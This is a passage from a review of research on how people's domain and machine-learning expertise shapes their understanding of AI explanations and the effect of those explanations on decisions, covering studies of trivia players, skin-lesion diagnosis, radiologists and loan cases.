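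Cohen and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how well the explanation matches the task. An LSAT question is an argument in words, so a reader can compare each step of a written explanation with the text. With a visual puzzle, the reader must first turn the written account back into shapes, as with the written directions for the maze. This fits Fok and Weld's theory quite well, but not their table, which lists rationales for logical reasoning among the explanations that don't allow verification.

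*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested fluent explanations that varied in how persuasive they were. The explanations increased people's reliance on the AI's predictions but did not meaningfully improve their average accuracy or how well their confidence matched their results. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions.

Confidence figures are useful only if they help people distinguish good answers from bad ones. On the puzzles, the model's probabilities were spread across the options and followed its accuracy fairly closely. Cohen and colleagues used them to design a policy that accepts the AI's answer when its probability is well above the next option's and otherwise leaves the puzzle to the person. When applied afterwards to the same data, this policy was right 69.5% of the time, more often than any group of participants, but it still needs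 a test on new puzzles. On the LSAT, the language model often gave its answer a probability near 100% whether or not the answer was right, so people couldn't use the probabilities to spot mistakes. A loan officer who saw "98% confident" beside every application would have the same problem.

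## How skill changes what people understand and prefer

Every argument for a form of explanation depends on assumptions about its readers. Doctors need medical knowledge to weigh evidence for and against a diagnosis, while a counterfactual is meant to make sense to someone who knows nothing about models. If readers are more or less skilled than the designer assumed, the system could explain more, less, or something else. When Paris compared descriptions of telephones, she asked whether the amount or the kind of explanation should change. She set aside the possibility that readers' goals matter more than their knowledge.

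### Sorting users by group, goal or knowledge

Mohseni and colleagues divide users into three groups, based on their work and how much they know about machine learning. AI novices use products that contain AI but have little or no training in it. They want to understand roughly how a system works, judge how much to rely on it, notice bias, and learn what it does with their data. Data experts, who include doctors as well as data scientists, use models in their work without knowing the technical details. They want to inspect, compare and tune those models. AI experts design models and want to interpret and debug them.

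Zhou and Danks group people by their goals. "Engineers" want to build or change a system, "users" want to get something done with it, and "affectees" don't operate it but feel its effects. Anyone who wants to understand the system's inner workings counts as an engineer, whatever their job title. With a face recognition system, the affectee is the person it identifies, who needs to know whether, for example, her appearance or the lighting determined the result.

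The formula x² − y² illustrates how little an affectee needs to know. A program could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply x − y by x + y. Someone who knows the formula can work out the effect of any change to the inputs without knowing which method the program uses.

Suresh and colleagues record what people know separately from what they need. Their three kinds of knowledge (formal, practical and personal) and three subject areas make nine combinations. Formal knowledge of the wider social setting, for instance, includes the history of redlining, in which American lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods. The three schemes would describe the people in the loan case roughly like this:

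| Person | Mohseni and colleagues | Zhou and Danks | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant without technical training | AI novice | Affectee | Personal knowledge of her own finances |
| Loan officer | Data expert | User | Formal and practical knowledge of lending |
| Engineer who built the model | AI expert | Engineer | Formal and practical knowledge of machine learning |
| Machine-learning engineer who applies for a loan | AI expert | Affectee | Knowledge of machine learning and of her own finances |

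The schemes differ most on the engineer who applies for a loan. Debugging tools wouldn't help her much, because she can't change the lender's model. Zhou and Danks seem right that what she needs to learn depends on her goal, but what the lender can show her depends on her training. She could use the full scoring rule, while another applicant might need a one-sentence explanation. Zhou and Danks advise designers to assume that affectees have little prior knowledge and to avoid jargon, which is a sensible default but would give her less information than she could use.

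Suresh and colleagues make a similar objection to sorting people by role. Doctors and patients both "consume" a diagnostic model's output, but they probably need different explanations because they know different amounts of medicine. An auditor may want as much detail about single cases as an engineer does but lack an engineer's training. However, Suresh and colleagues' own scheme requires a designer to find out much more about each user. The two groups of researchers disagree less than they seem to, since Mohseni and colleagues describe their categories mainly as a convenient way to organise the research and accept that goals overlap.

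### Who should get more

People who think the right amount of explanation depends on skill disagree about whether novices or experts need more. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail. A senior nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* similarly thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do because they are still learning. Mohseni and colleagues expect experts to want more. They say a machine-learning specialist may want highly detailed pictures of a network, while people using an everyday product don't expect a full account of every answer.

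Both could be right, because they are talking about different skills. The junior nurse lacks domain expertise and needs more explanation of the medicine, while the specialist has machine-learning expertise and wants more about the network. Giving either of them more of what the other wants wouldn't help, so the disagreement is largely about what kind of explanation to give, rather than how much.

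In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They found that the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines, while the AI experts concentrated on providing technical characteristics and performance figures. A clinician could not tell from more performance figures what to do when the system raises an alarm.

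Experience may also matter less than the difficulty of the case. Only two of the 14 clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* linked the need for an explanation to experience, while six linked it to the complexity of the patient's condition or the decision. One nurse thought a prediction about when a bed would become free needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which is easy to confuse with chronic lung disease. By that reasoning, a senior doctor with a hard case may need more explanation than a junior one with an easy case. These are the opinions of a small group, who may misjudge what would help them.

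### The expertise reversal effect

Educational psychology has better evidence on how much explanation to give. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews experiments in which guidance that helped beginners stopped helping more advanced learners and sometimes held them back. In one line of research, trainees who were new to electrical wiring diagrams learned more when the diagrams came with explanatory text, but after more training they did better with the diagrams alone. In another, apprentices at first learned more from worked examples, and later from solving problems themselves.

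The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few new items in mind at once. The text gives beginners a mental model of the circuit that they don't yet have. Advanced learners already have one, but they still have to read the text and match it against what they know, which takes attention and adds nothing.

A true reversal is a stronger claim than saying that experts benefit less. These invented test scores show the difference:

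| Learners | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 50% | 65% |
| Advanced, if guidance merely adds nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Advanced, if the effect reverses | 85% | 80% |

To tell whether guidance helps or hinders advanced learners, researchers need four groups: beginners with and without guidance, and advanced learners with and without it. If everyone gets guidance, the advanced learners will score higher than the beginners either way, and researchers can't tell whether they would have done better without it.

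Applied to AI, the effect predicts that a sentence explaining why late payments are a warning sign should help a trainee loan officer and slightly hinder one with twenty years in lending. It also implies that explanations should get shorter as an officer gets used to a particular model. But the harm comes from telling people what they already know. If a model treats a missed phone bill like a missed mortgage payment, an experienced officer would not already know that, and would probably find it more useful than a trainee would. The effect is therefore a good reason to remove familiar material for experts, as Wallis and Shortliffe's program did, but not to give them less explanation overall.

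Few experiments on AI explanations come close to testing this. Mohseni and colleagues describe a study by Coppers and colleagues in which explanations did not necessarily improve professional translators' experience. The translators seemed to prefer the system with explanations when these went beyond what they readily knew. That matches the prediction, but the study concerned experts' preferences, so it can't show that the same explanations would have helped beginners.

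Some AI explanations, however, may help beginners least. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) discusses an experiment by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations increased trust among domain experts but not among non-experts. Ford and Keane suggest that experts add their own knowledge to an explanation that means little to anyone without it. This doesn't refute the expertise reversal effect, because an increase in trust doesn't show that people learned more. But unlike teaching materials, many AI explanations aren't written for beginners. A SHAP chart of a patient's blood tests, for example, gives beginners numbers that they lack the medical knowledge to interpret.

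### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Ford and Keane ran one of the few experiments to vary domain expertise directly. They recruited 96 native English speakers online and asked them to check a neural network's labels for handwritten digits. Half of the digits were familiar Arabic numerals, and half were in the script of Kannada, a language spoken in southern India. Each participant was an expert in one script and a beginner in the other, so differences in general ability or effort between groups can't explain the results.

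The experiment went as follows:

1. Before each half, participants saw a typical image of each digit with its name, and learned that people write the digits in different ways.
2. They then saw 21 handwritten digits, one at a time, each with the network's label. Twelve labels were right and nine were wrong.
3. Each digit came with an example-based explanation, the three most similar images from the network's training data.
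4. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct and how helpful the explanation was.

Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the label and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejecting it.

| Measure | Familiar digits | Unfamiliar digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness when the label was right | 4.77 | 4.37 |
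| Helpfulness when the label was wrong | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Time per item when the label was right | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Time per item when the label was wrong | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The percentages seem to leave out neutral ratings. If so, people accepted 57% of the wrong labels on unfamiliar digits, slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing. They missed far more of these errors than errors in familiar digits, but spent no longer on them. Their trust in the system and satisfaction with it did not differ significantly between the two halves.

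The beginners could usually see that a correctly labelled digit resembled the examples, but they didn't know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different one. English speakers know that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and still not be an 8, because an 8 also has a closed loop at the top. Nobody can learn this about Kannada from one typical image and three similar ones. Ford and Keane suggest giving non-experts information about the variation within each class. One way would be to show digits that only just belong to a class next to ones that only just don't. An English speaker checking Arabic numerals wouldn't need this. So the experiment suggests that beginners and experts need different information, and that showing beginners additional similar images might not help.

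Ford and Keane write that the examples given as explanations did not improve people's ability to spot wrong labels on unfamiliar digits, but their study can't establish this because everyone saw the examples. An earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues included a group that saw no examples, though only for familiar digits. In that experiment, people who saw examples still recognised errors as errors but judged them less harshly. It is an open question whether examples would make beginners even more lenient.

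The study also compared a lifetime of reading numerals with a few minutes spent on a new script, a much wider gap in skill than that between a junior doctor and a consultant. Wrong labels made up 43% of the items, although the network was about 96% accurate, so participants saw errors far more often than real users would.

### Training in machine learning

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) compared ten machine-learning novices with ten experts. They added explanations to DashAI, a program that lets people train models without programming, and participants used three types of chart. The first showed how a prediction changes as a single input changes. The second ranked the inputs by how much worse the model does when each input's values are shuffled. The third used KernelSHAP to explain a single prediction.

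All 20 participants managed to produce and analyse the ranking chart, 18 managed the chart for a single input, and 16 managed KernelSHAP. They then rated the explanations on eight qualities, including usefulness, completeness and accuracy. Novices gave higher ratings overall, while experts were more critical of how complete and detailed the explanations were.

The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.082. If novices and experts in general gave the same ratings, a gap at least this large would appear in about 8% of studies like this one, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. But with only ten people in each group, a test will miss all but large differences. Abarca and colleagues also reduced each person's average rating to above or below the median before they ran the test, which discards information. The result suggests there may be a difference, and it is worth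 testing in a larger study.

Half of the participants saw the three charts one at a time and half saw them together. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.38), but this test of how much to show at once was small, and it too could have missed an effect.

Abarca and colleagues conclude that novices benefit from simple visual explanations, while experts need more depth. The participants' ratings can't establish that benefit. The study reports success rates for all 20 participants together, so the four who failed with KernelSHAP could have been novices, experts or both. Novices also rated the accuracy of the explanations, which someone without machine-learning training can hardly judge. The experts' complaints may have been correct, since the more expert data scientists in the survey by Kaur and colleagues also read such charts better.

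*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants judged robots that explained their actions in different ways, including in sentences and in bare numbers. Both groups trusted the numbers too much, but for different reasons. People with an AI background took them as a sign of a logical process they could analyse, while people without one took numbers they couldn't follow as a sign of an intelligent machine.

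An average rating would hide this difference, because two groups can give a robot the same score for opposite reasons. The groups would also need different remedies. People with an AI background might need to know what the numbers measure and what can't be learned from them, while for the others it may be better to leave the numbers out. So equal ratings don't show that skill makes no difference, and novices may give explanations higher ratings without being better served by them.

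### Liking an explanation and understanding it

In *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021) gave experts and lay users visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions, then tested their understanding and asked which they preferred. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood them significantly less well than the textual ones, so a designer who asked only about preferences would have chosen the worse form for them. In a second round, lay users understood a combination of pictures and text better than pictures alone and found it no harder to use.

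Specialists' preferences can mislead, as beginners' can. The machine-learning specialists who tried TalkToModel did far better with it than with the dashboard, but only about half expected to use it more.

Clinicians also do not always prefer to use the explanations they find easier to understand. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), they rated descriptions of similar patients as more understandable than LIME's highlighted words, but ranked similar patients last for use in real clinical settings. Perhaps they doubted that a few similar patients were a sound basis for a prediction, or did not want to read several records for each prediction. Neither result measures whether they understood the model, because they judged for themselves how understandable the explanations were.

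Counterfactual explanations can affect satisfaction and understanding differently. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites work in which counterfactuals improved people's measured comprehension without always making them more satisfied. It also cites a study in which they increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve prediction accuracy over simpler approaches. Researchers therefore can't correct satisfaction ratings for a consistent bias, because the ratings may overstate or understate understanding.

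According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, physicians and people standing in for patients read clinical scenarios with AI explanations. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactuals than the physicians did.

The result fits Zhou and Danks's account, because patients are affectees and a counterfactual shows them what would have made a difference. It also fits the view that people with less medical knowledge want a different kind of explanation. Comparing physicians with patients can't separate these two accounts, because the groups differ in both goals and knowledge. A study could separate the accounts by also asking physicians to imagine receiving the diagnosis themselves. If physicians then liked counterfactuals more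 too, that would favor the account based on goals.

Patients who are satisfied with an explanation may still have misunderstood it. A patient who hears that the system would not have diagnosed heart disease without the chest pain could conclude that stopping the pain would cure the disease. Doctors are much less likely to make this mistake, so the explanation could be harmless for them, but they don't want it as much as patients do.

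Studies that collect only ratings are especially poor at showing how skill matters, because skill affects how people rate an explanation as well as how well they understand it. When novices rate an explanation higher than experts do, it may have taught them more, they may have expected less, or they may not have noticed what was missing. Each case calls for a different design. According to Mohseni and colleagues, researchers commonly test AI novices in controlled experiments but mainly ask domain and AI experts whether they are satisfied with the design. Results from these two kinds of study are little help in comparing novices with experts.

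Ratings are still useful because people ignore explanations that take too much effort, as Gregor and Benbasat found, so an explanation that users dislike may help nobody even if it is clear. A refused applicant may also reasonably care whether an explanation feels respectful. But to show that novices and experts need different explanations, researchers need to test both groups with and without the explanation. They could ask participants what the model will do in a new case, or use questions the explanation can't answer, as Xuan and colleagues did with their credit card charts. Even people who score well on such a test may not make better decisions, as the apartment experiments showed.

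## How skill changes the effect of explanations on decisions

Researchers also measure whether people who see explanations make more accurate decisions, but an average over all those decisions can mislead. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and a hospital tests two explanations against the AI's bare answer. These invented figures show how each explanation changes doctors' accuracy, in percentage points:

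| Explanation | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades doctors to follow the AI more often | +6 | −14 | +2 |
| Helps doctors tell good advice from bad | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The overall change is

a × (change when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (change when the AI is wrong)

where a is the AI's accuracy. At 80% the two explanations look equally good. If the hospital then uses the AI on harder cases, where it is right only 65% of the time, the persuasive explanation lowers accuracy by 1 point, while the other still raises it by 2. Researchers who test people mostly on cases that the AI gets right will therefore make a persuasive explanation look helpful.

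Averages are even less useful for understanding the effect of skill. If an AI hardly changes an expert's accuracy, she may have ignored it, or its good advice may have helped her as much as its bad advice hurt. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by measuring her accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

### Trivia players with a computer teammate

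An early comparison of experts and novices used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players see a question one word at a time, with clues that start hard and get easier. A player can interrupt at any point to answer, and gains ten points if right or loses five if wrong. Someone with a computer teammate has to keep deciding whether its current guess is good enough to answer with.

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, recruited 40 Quizbowl enthusiasts from an online forum and 40 crowdworkers. The computer matched each question to Wikipedia pages and old quiz questions. It could show any combination of three things:

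- its ten best guesses, with a score for each
- the words in the question that had led it to its top guess
- evidence, meaning the passages in its training data that best matched the question

The model was simple enough that the highlights and evidence came directly from its calculation, so they were faithful. After excluding players who answered very few questions, Feng and Boyd-Graber had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. They estimated how much each form of explanation improved accuracy, allowing for differences between players and between questions.

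Experts benefited most from highlighted words, and novices from evidence. Seeing both together gave experts an extra benefit but not novices, perhaps because novices had too much to read in the time. On a question describing the essay "Civil Disobedience", three experts who saw a passage about Thoreau's refusal to pay a poll tax answered correctly before the question was half over. No expert without the passage answered correctly until 72% of the way through.

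The novices also became too bold. Without help, they buzzed much later than the experts. With explanations, they buzzed at about the same point but were still less accurate. They answered more questions correctly early on, but also buzzed more often on the computer's wrong guesses. Experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions, but occasionally ignored good ones too. Three rejected the computer's correct guess of Copernicus, possibly because the supporting passage contained a confusing "not".

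These results suggest that experts and novices benefit from different forms of explanation. But the experts competed against each other while the novices played alone, and competition affects when people buzz. The evidence panel also showed the computer's top guess, so some of its benefit may have come from that guess rather than the passage.

### Lay people judging moles

Language models can now give a form of explanation that the Quizbowl program couldn't. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with older forms in two experiments on skin disease.

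In the first, 623 members of the public looked at photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They had a short lesson beforehand. Everyone saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Each person received the AI's answers in one of four forms:

1. The answer with a confidence figure.
2. The answer with a heat map of the areas that contributed to it.
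3. The answer with three similar images that had the same label.
4. The answer with a short justification by a language model, GPT-4V.

The table shows how each form changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with confidence figure | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
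| Language model's justification | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The summary gives the same figures for justifications, rounded to 13 and 21.

The justifications did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong, as a persuasive explanation would. They did better overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If both effects stayed the same size, justifications would do worse than the bare answer only if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

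The exact sizes of the gaps between the justification and the bare answer are uncertain, and neither gap is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.183 when the AI was right and 0.108 when it was wrong). But the justifications significantly widened the difference between these two kinds of case (p = 0.032). This is reasonable evidence that the justifications made lay people follow the AI more closely.

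On accuracy alone, lay people did best with the most persuasive form. The case against it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Across all four forms, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points. Half of the photographs showed moles, so accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about 1 point. The AI mostly reduced false alarms, and missing a melanoma is far more harmful than worrying about a mole.

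The researchers produced the justifications by giving GPT-4V each photograph with a diagnosis from a separate image model and asking for reasons. GPT-4V had no information about how the image model reached the diagnosis, so it could not describe that process faithfully, and it had to generate reasons even when the diagnosis was wrong. When the image model labelled one harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma.

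Lay people seem to have paid little attention to how good the justifications were. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, people improved more with low-rated justifications than with low-rated heat maps or similar images. The researchers prompted GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, and they acknowledge that this may have made it sound more confident. A justification that admitted doubt might do less harm. The experiment was in 2024, and today's models probably make fewer mistakes but also write more convincingly, so the balance of benefit and harm could now be different.

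### Whether physicians resisted bad advice

The second experiment gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for six years on average. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and at least one of their diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. The table shows the estimated gain in accuracy with each form of support, in percentage points.

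| What physicians saw | First diagnosis right | One of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with confidence figure | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Language model's justification | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The experiment covered in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's report for MIT News, doesn't establish that explanations hold physicians back. Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction, which is true of their first diagnosis, but the 8.1-point gap between the prediction and the justification could easily be chance. The preprint gives its p-value as 0.268 in the text and 0.205 in a supplementary table, and neither is close to significance. Counting all three diagnoses, physicians did best with the heat map.

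Xu and colleagues argue that physicians' expertise protects them from bad AI advice. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by about 2 points at most, whatever form of support they had. The lead author told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Suppose 100 physicians see a photograph that the AI has misdiagnosed, and 12 of them know the right answer. If the other 88 all switched from their own wrong diagnosis to the AI's, the group's accuracy would stay at 12%. Lay people had much more accuracy to lose, since they were right about 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. To measure resistance, researchers would need to count how many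 physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The physicians also left much of the good advice unused. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but with its help the physicians' first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time. So when the AI was right, they put its answer first in only about two cases in five, though they included it among their three diagnoses in up to three in four. Someone who treats the AI's answer as one more possibility is hard to mislead but also gains less from it.

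Xu and colleagues' second measure has a similar weakness. It classes participants as "deferential" if they were right only on cases that the AI also got right, so it can include people who ignore the AI but lack skill. If the AI misdiagnosed two photographs, a physician who ignored it and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each would get both wrong about 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI and had a 70% chance of being right about each would get both wrong only 9% of the time.

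That also affects the study's conclusion that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, compared with 72.5% for the others. But less accurate people are more likely to be wrong on the two cases the AI got wrong, even without its advice, so the definition of "deferential" produces some of this difference.

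### The same task at different levels of training

Because lay people and physicians had done different tasks, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians (p = 0.037) and 7.3 points lower among people who reported knowing more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

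This is the study's best evidence that domain expertise protects people from an AI's mistakes, because a difference between tasks can't explain it. It is still not conclusive. Even if everyone ignored the AI, people who know more about skin disease would be right about more of the cases the AI gets wrong, so they would count as deferential less often.

An AI's explanations can mislead even medical students, as Khanna, Wang and colleagues found in *AI Transparency Paradox*. They gave 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 diagnostic cases each. The students estimated the probability of each diagnosis before and after seeing GPT-4's advice, and earned more for accurate estimates. GPT-4 was right 73.4% of the time. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

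Khanna and colleagues report an overall gain of 3.2 points. Weighting the two effects by how often each kind of case occurred gives only about 1.9:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9

The gains alone come to 3.2, so the reported figure seems to leave out the losses. The benefit is still positive, but smaller than reported.

The effect depended on how sure the students already were. Among those most uncertain about a case, explained advice raised accuracy by 13.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 14.4 when the advice was wrong. The accuracy of confident students hardly changed. Since all of them were medical students, this suggests that a person's uncertainty about the particular case matters as well as their general level of training. A senior doctor with an unfamiliar case could be as open to persuasion as a student. However, confident students can be wrong, and those who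 are will miss the benefit of good advice.

The students underestimated the explanations' persuasive effect on them by 23%. Their estimates implied that they treated explained advice as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. So they could partly tell good advice from bad, but they trusted even the bad advice more than GPT-4's record justified.

Explanations may affect confidence differently in people with more training. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely when they saw the language model's justifications (a correlation of 0.49) than when they worked without the AI (0.08). For lay people, justifications of wrong answers made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. A physician who knows when she might be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist, so a justification could help her even if it doesn't improve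 her diagnosis.

### Specialists in skin disease

Primary care physicians are medical experts, but as generalists they may know little about rare skin conditions, so dermatologists are a better test of how explanations affect people with deep domain expertise.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists had a mean accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations (p = 0.013). Accuracy here is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles identified correctly. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did not change.

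An earlier study with the same kind of explanation, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Unlike a general heat map, these explanations were precise and used dermatologists' own terms.

So explanations can help some specialists a little. But we can't tell from an average gain of 2.8 points whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's mistakes or followed it more often when it was right. The rise in trust is welcome only if trust rose more when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

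### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants got the AI's help. Half diagnosed each photograph alone and then again with the AI's help. The other half had help from the start, and then reconsidered their diagnosis with the AI's answer hidden.

Showing the AI's answer first may anchor people, so that they stay close to the first answer they see. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. In the preprint, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer and justification first. Among lay people, it was 8.4 points higher on average across the four forms.

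None of these differences was statistically significant after adjustment for the participants' other characteristics. Each of the eight combinations of order and support had only about 19 physicians, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect or shown a large difference by chance. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders for lay people (p = 0.650) and physicians (p = 0.572).

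Other evidence on deciding before seeing the AI's advice is mixed. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the model's formula no longer made people do worse if they first made their own estimate. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, and made little difference afterwards. Both results could arise because people who have committed to an answer are less likely to change it, which helps them when the AI is wrong and hurts them when it is right. Deciding first is therefore most attractive for people who are often right without help, and it would have done little for physicians whose accuracy started at 11.5%.

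### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, explanations by a language model helped, which seems to contradict the result for primary care physicians. The participants were 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description of the patient and at least one scan, and typed each diagnosis as free text.

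One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4. Of these three, one group got a short standard answer, one got a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and one got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table compares the three kinds of advice. Its last two columns show how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Where a range is given, the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

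| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for its first choice | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (p = 0.001), and it was 7.2 points larger than the gain from the short answer (p = 0.040). But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One more correct diagnosis could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points, if none of them would have solved that case when given the wrong diagnosis. More accurate diagnoses could therefore account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

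Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of its correctness. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists given step-by-step reasoning still did better than those given the short answer (p = 0.016). When they looked only at cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists given it were right 94.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% for those given the ranked list. These were probably the easier cases, which left little room for improvement. The advantage over the short answer also weakened (p = 0.081) after a separate adjustment for the radiologists' experience and computer skills.

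The researchers think step-by-step reasoning worked because it let radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was correct. The figures for wrong diagnoses support this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the short answer, so the reasoning did not make them better at rejecting mistakes. It didn't make them noticeably worse either, unlike the justifications given to lay people.

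The ranked list did badly, which is surprising, since doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete to doctors, so they don't look for a sixth diagnosis. The result may not count against Miller's proposal to show people evidence for and against several options, because GPT-4's list ranked the options and showed which fitted best, so the radiologists were still getting a recommendation.

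The effect of step-by-step reasoning did not clearly depend on skill within this group. The pattern was similar for radiologists with more than 12 years in the field and those with less. Specialists working on cases from their own area gained 13.0 points from the reasoning (p = 0.003) and 7.9 from the short answer (p = 0.057). All the participants were trained radiologists, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners.

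### What could reconcile the two studies

A small benefit of 2 points would fit both results, although they seem to point in opposite directions. For the physicians' first diagnosis, Xu and colleagues estimate that justifications did 8.1 points worse than the bare answer, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. For the radiologists, Spitzer and colleagues estimate that step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than the short answer, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points better.

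There are also good reasons why the true effects might differ. Xu and colleagues gave every group the same diagnoses, so any difference between groups came from the form of support. Their study is therefore the cleaner test of the effect of reading an explanation. A hospital choosing how to set up a language model might reasonably care more about the result for radiologists, since the hospital would get the better diagnoses along with the reasoning.

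The explanations shown to radiologists were the reasoning GPT-4 generated to reach its own diagnosis, while those shown to physicians were GPT-4V's justifications of another model's diagnosis. The reasoning shown to radiologists also cited facts from the written case, such as a patient's years of blindness in one eye or the masses in her liver. A radiologist could check these against the description and the scans, and Fok and Weld think this kind of checking makes explanations useful. A claim that a rash has an irregular border is harder for a physician to check if the photograph is ambiguous.

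Finally, the radiologists were working in their own specialty and the primary care physicians were not. On cases where the three kinds of advice were either all correct or all incorrect, radiologists without AI were right 77.6% of the time. Even if those cases were easy, that is far above the physicians' 11.5%. Both studies tested medical experts, but the radiologists knew enough to judge a suggested diagnosis, while many of the physicians could not have made the correct diagnosis themselves.

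### Explanations and team performance

Explanations look more helpful in some studies because the AI in them never made a mistake. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube and colleagues gave physicians correct advice about chest X-rays, with or without marks on the image showing what the advice referred to. Physicians were most accurate with marked advice from an AI, and non-radiologists benefited considerably more than radiologists. This is good evidence that less specialised doctors can use a correct explanation, but the study didn't test how marks in the wrong place would affect them.

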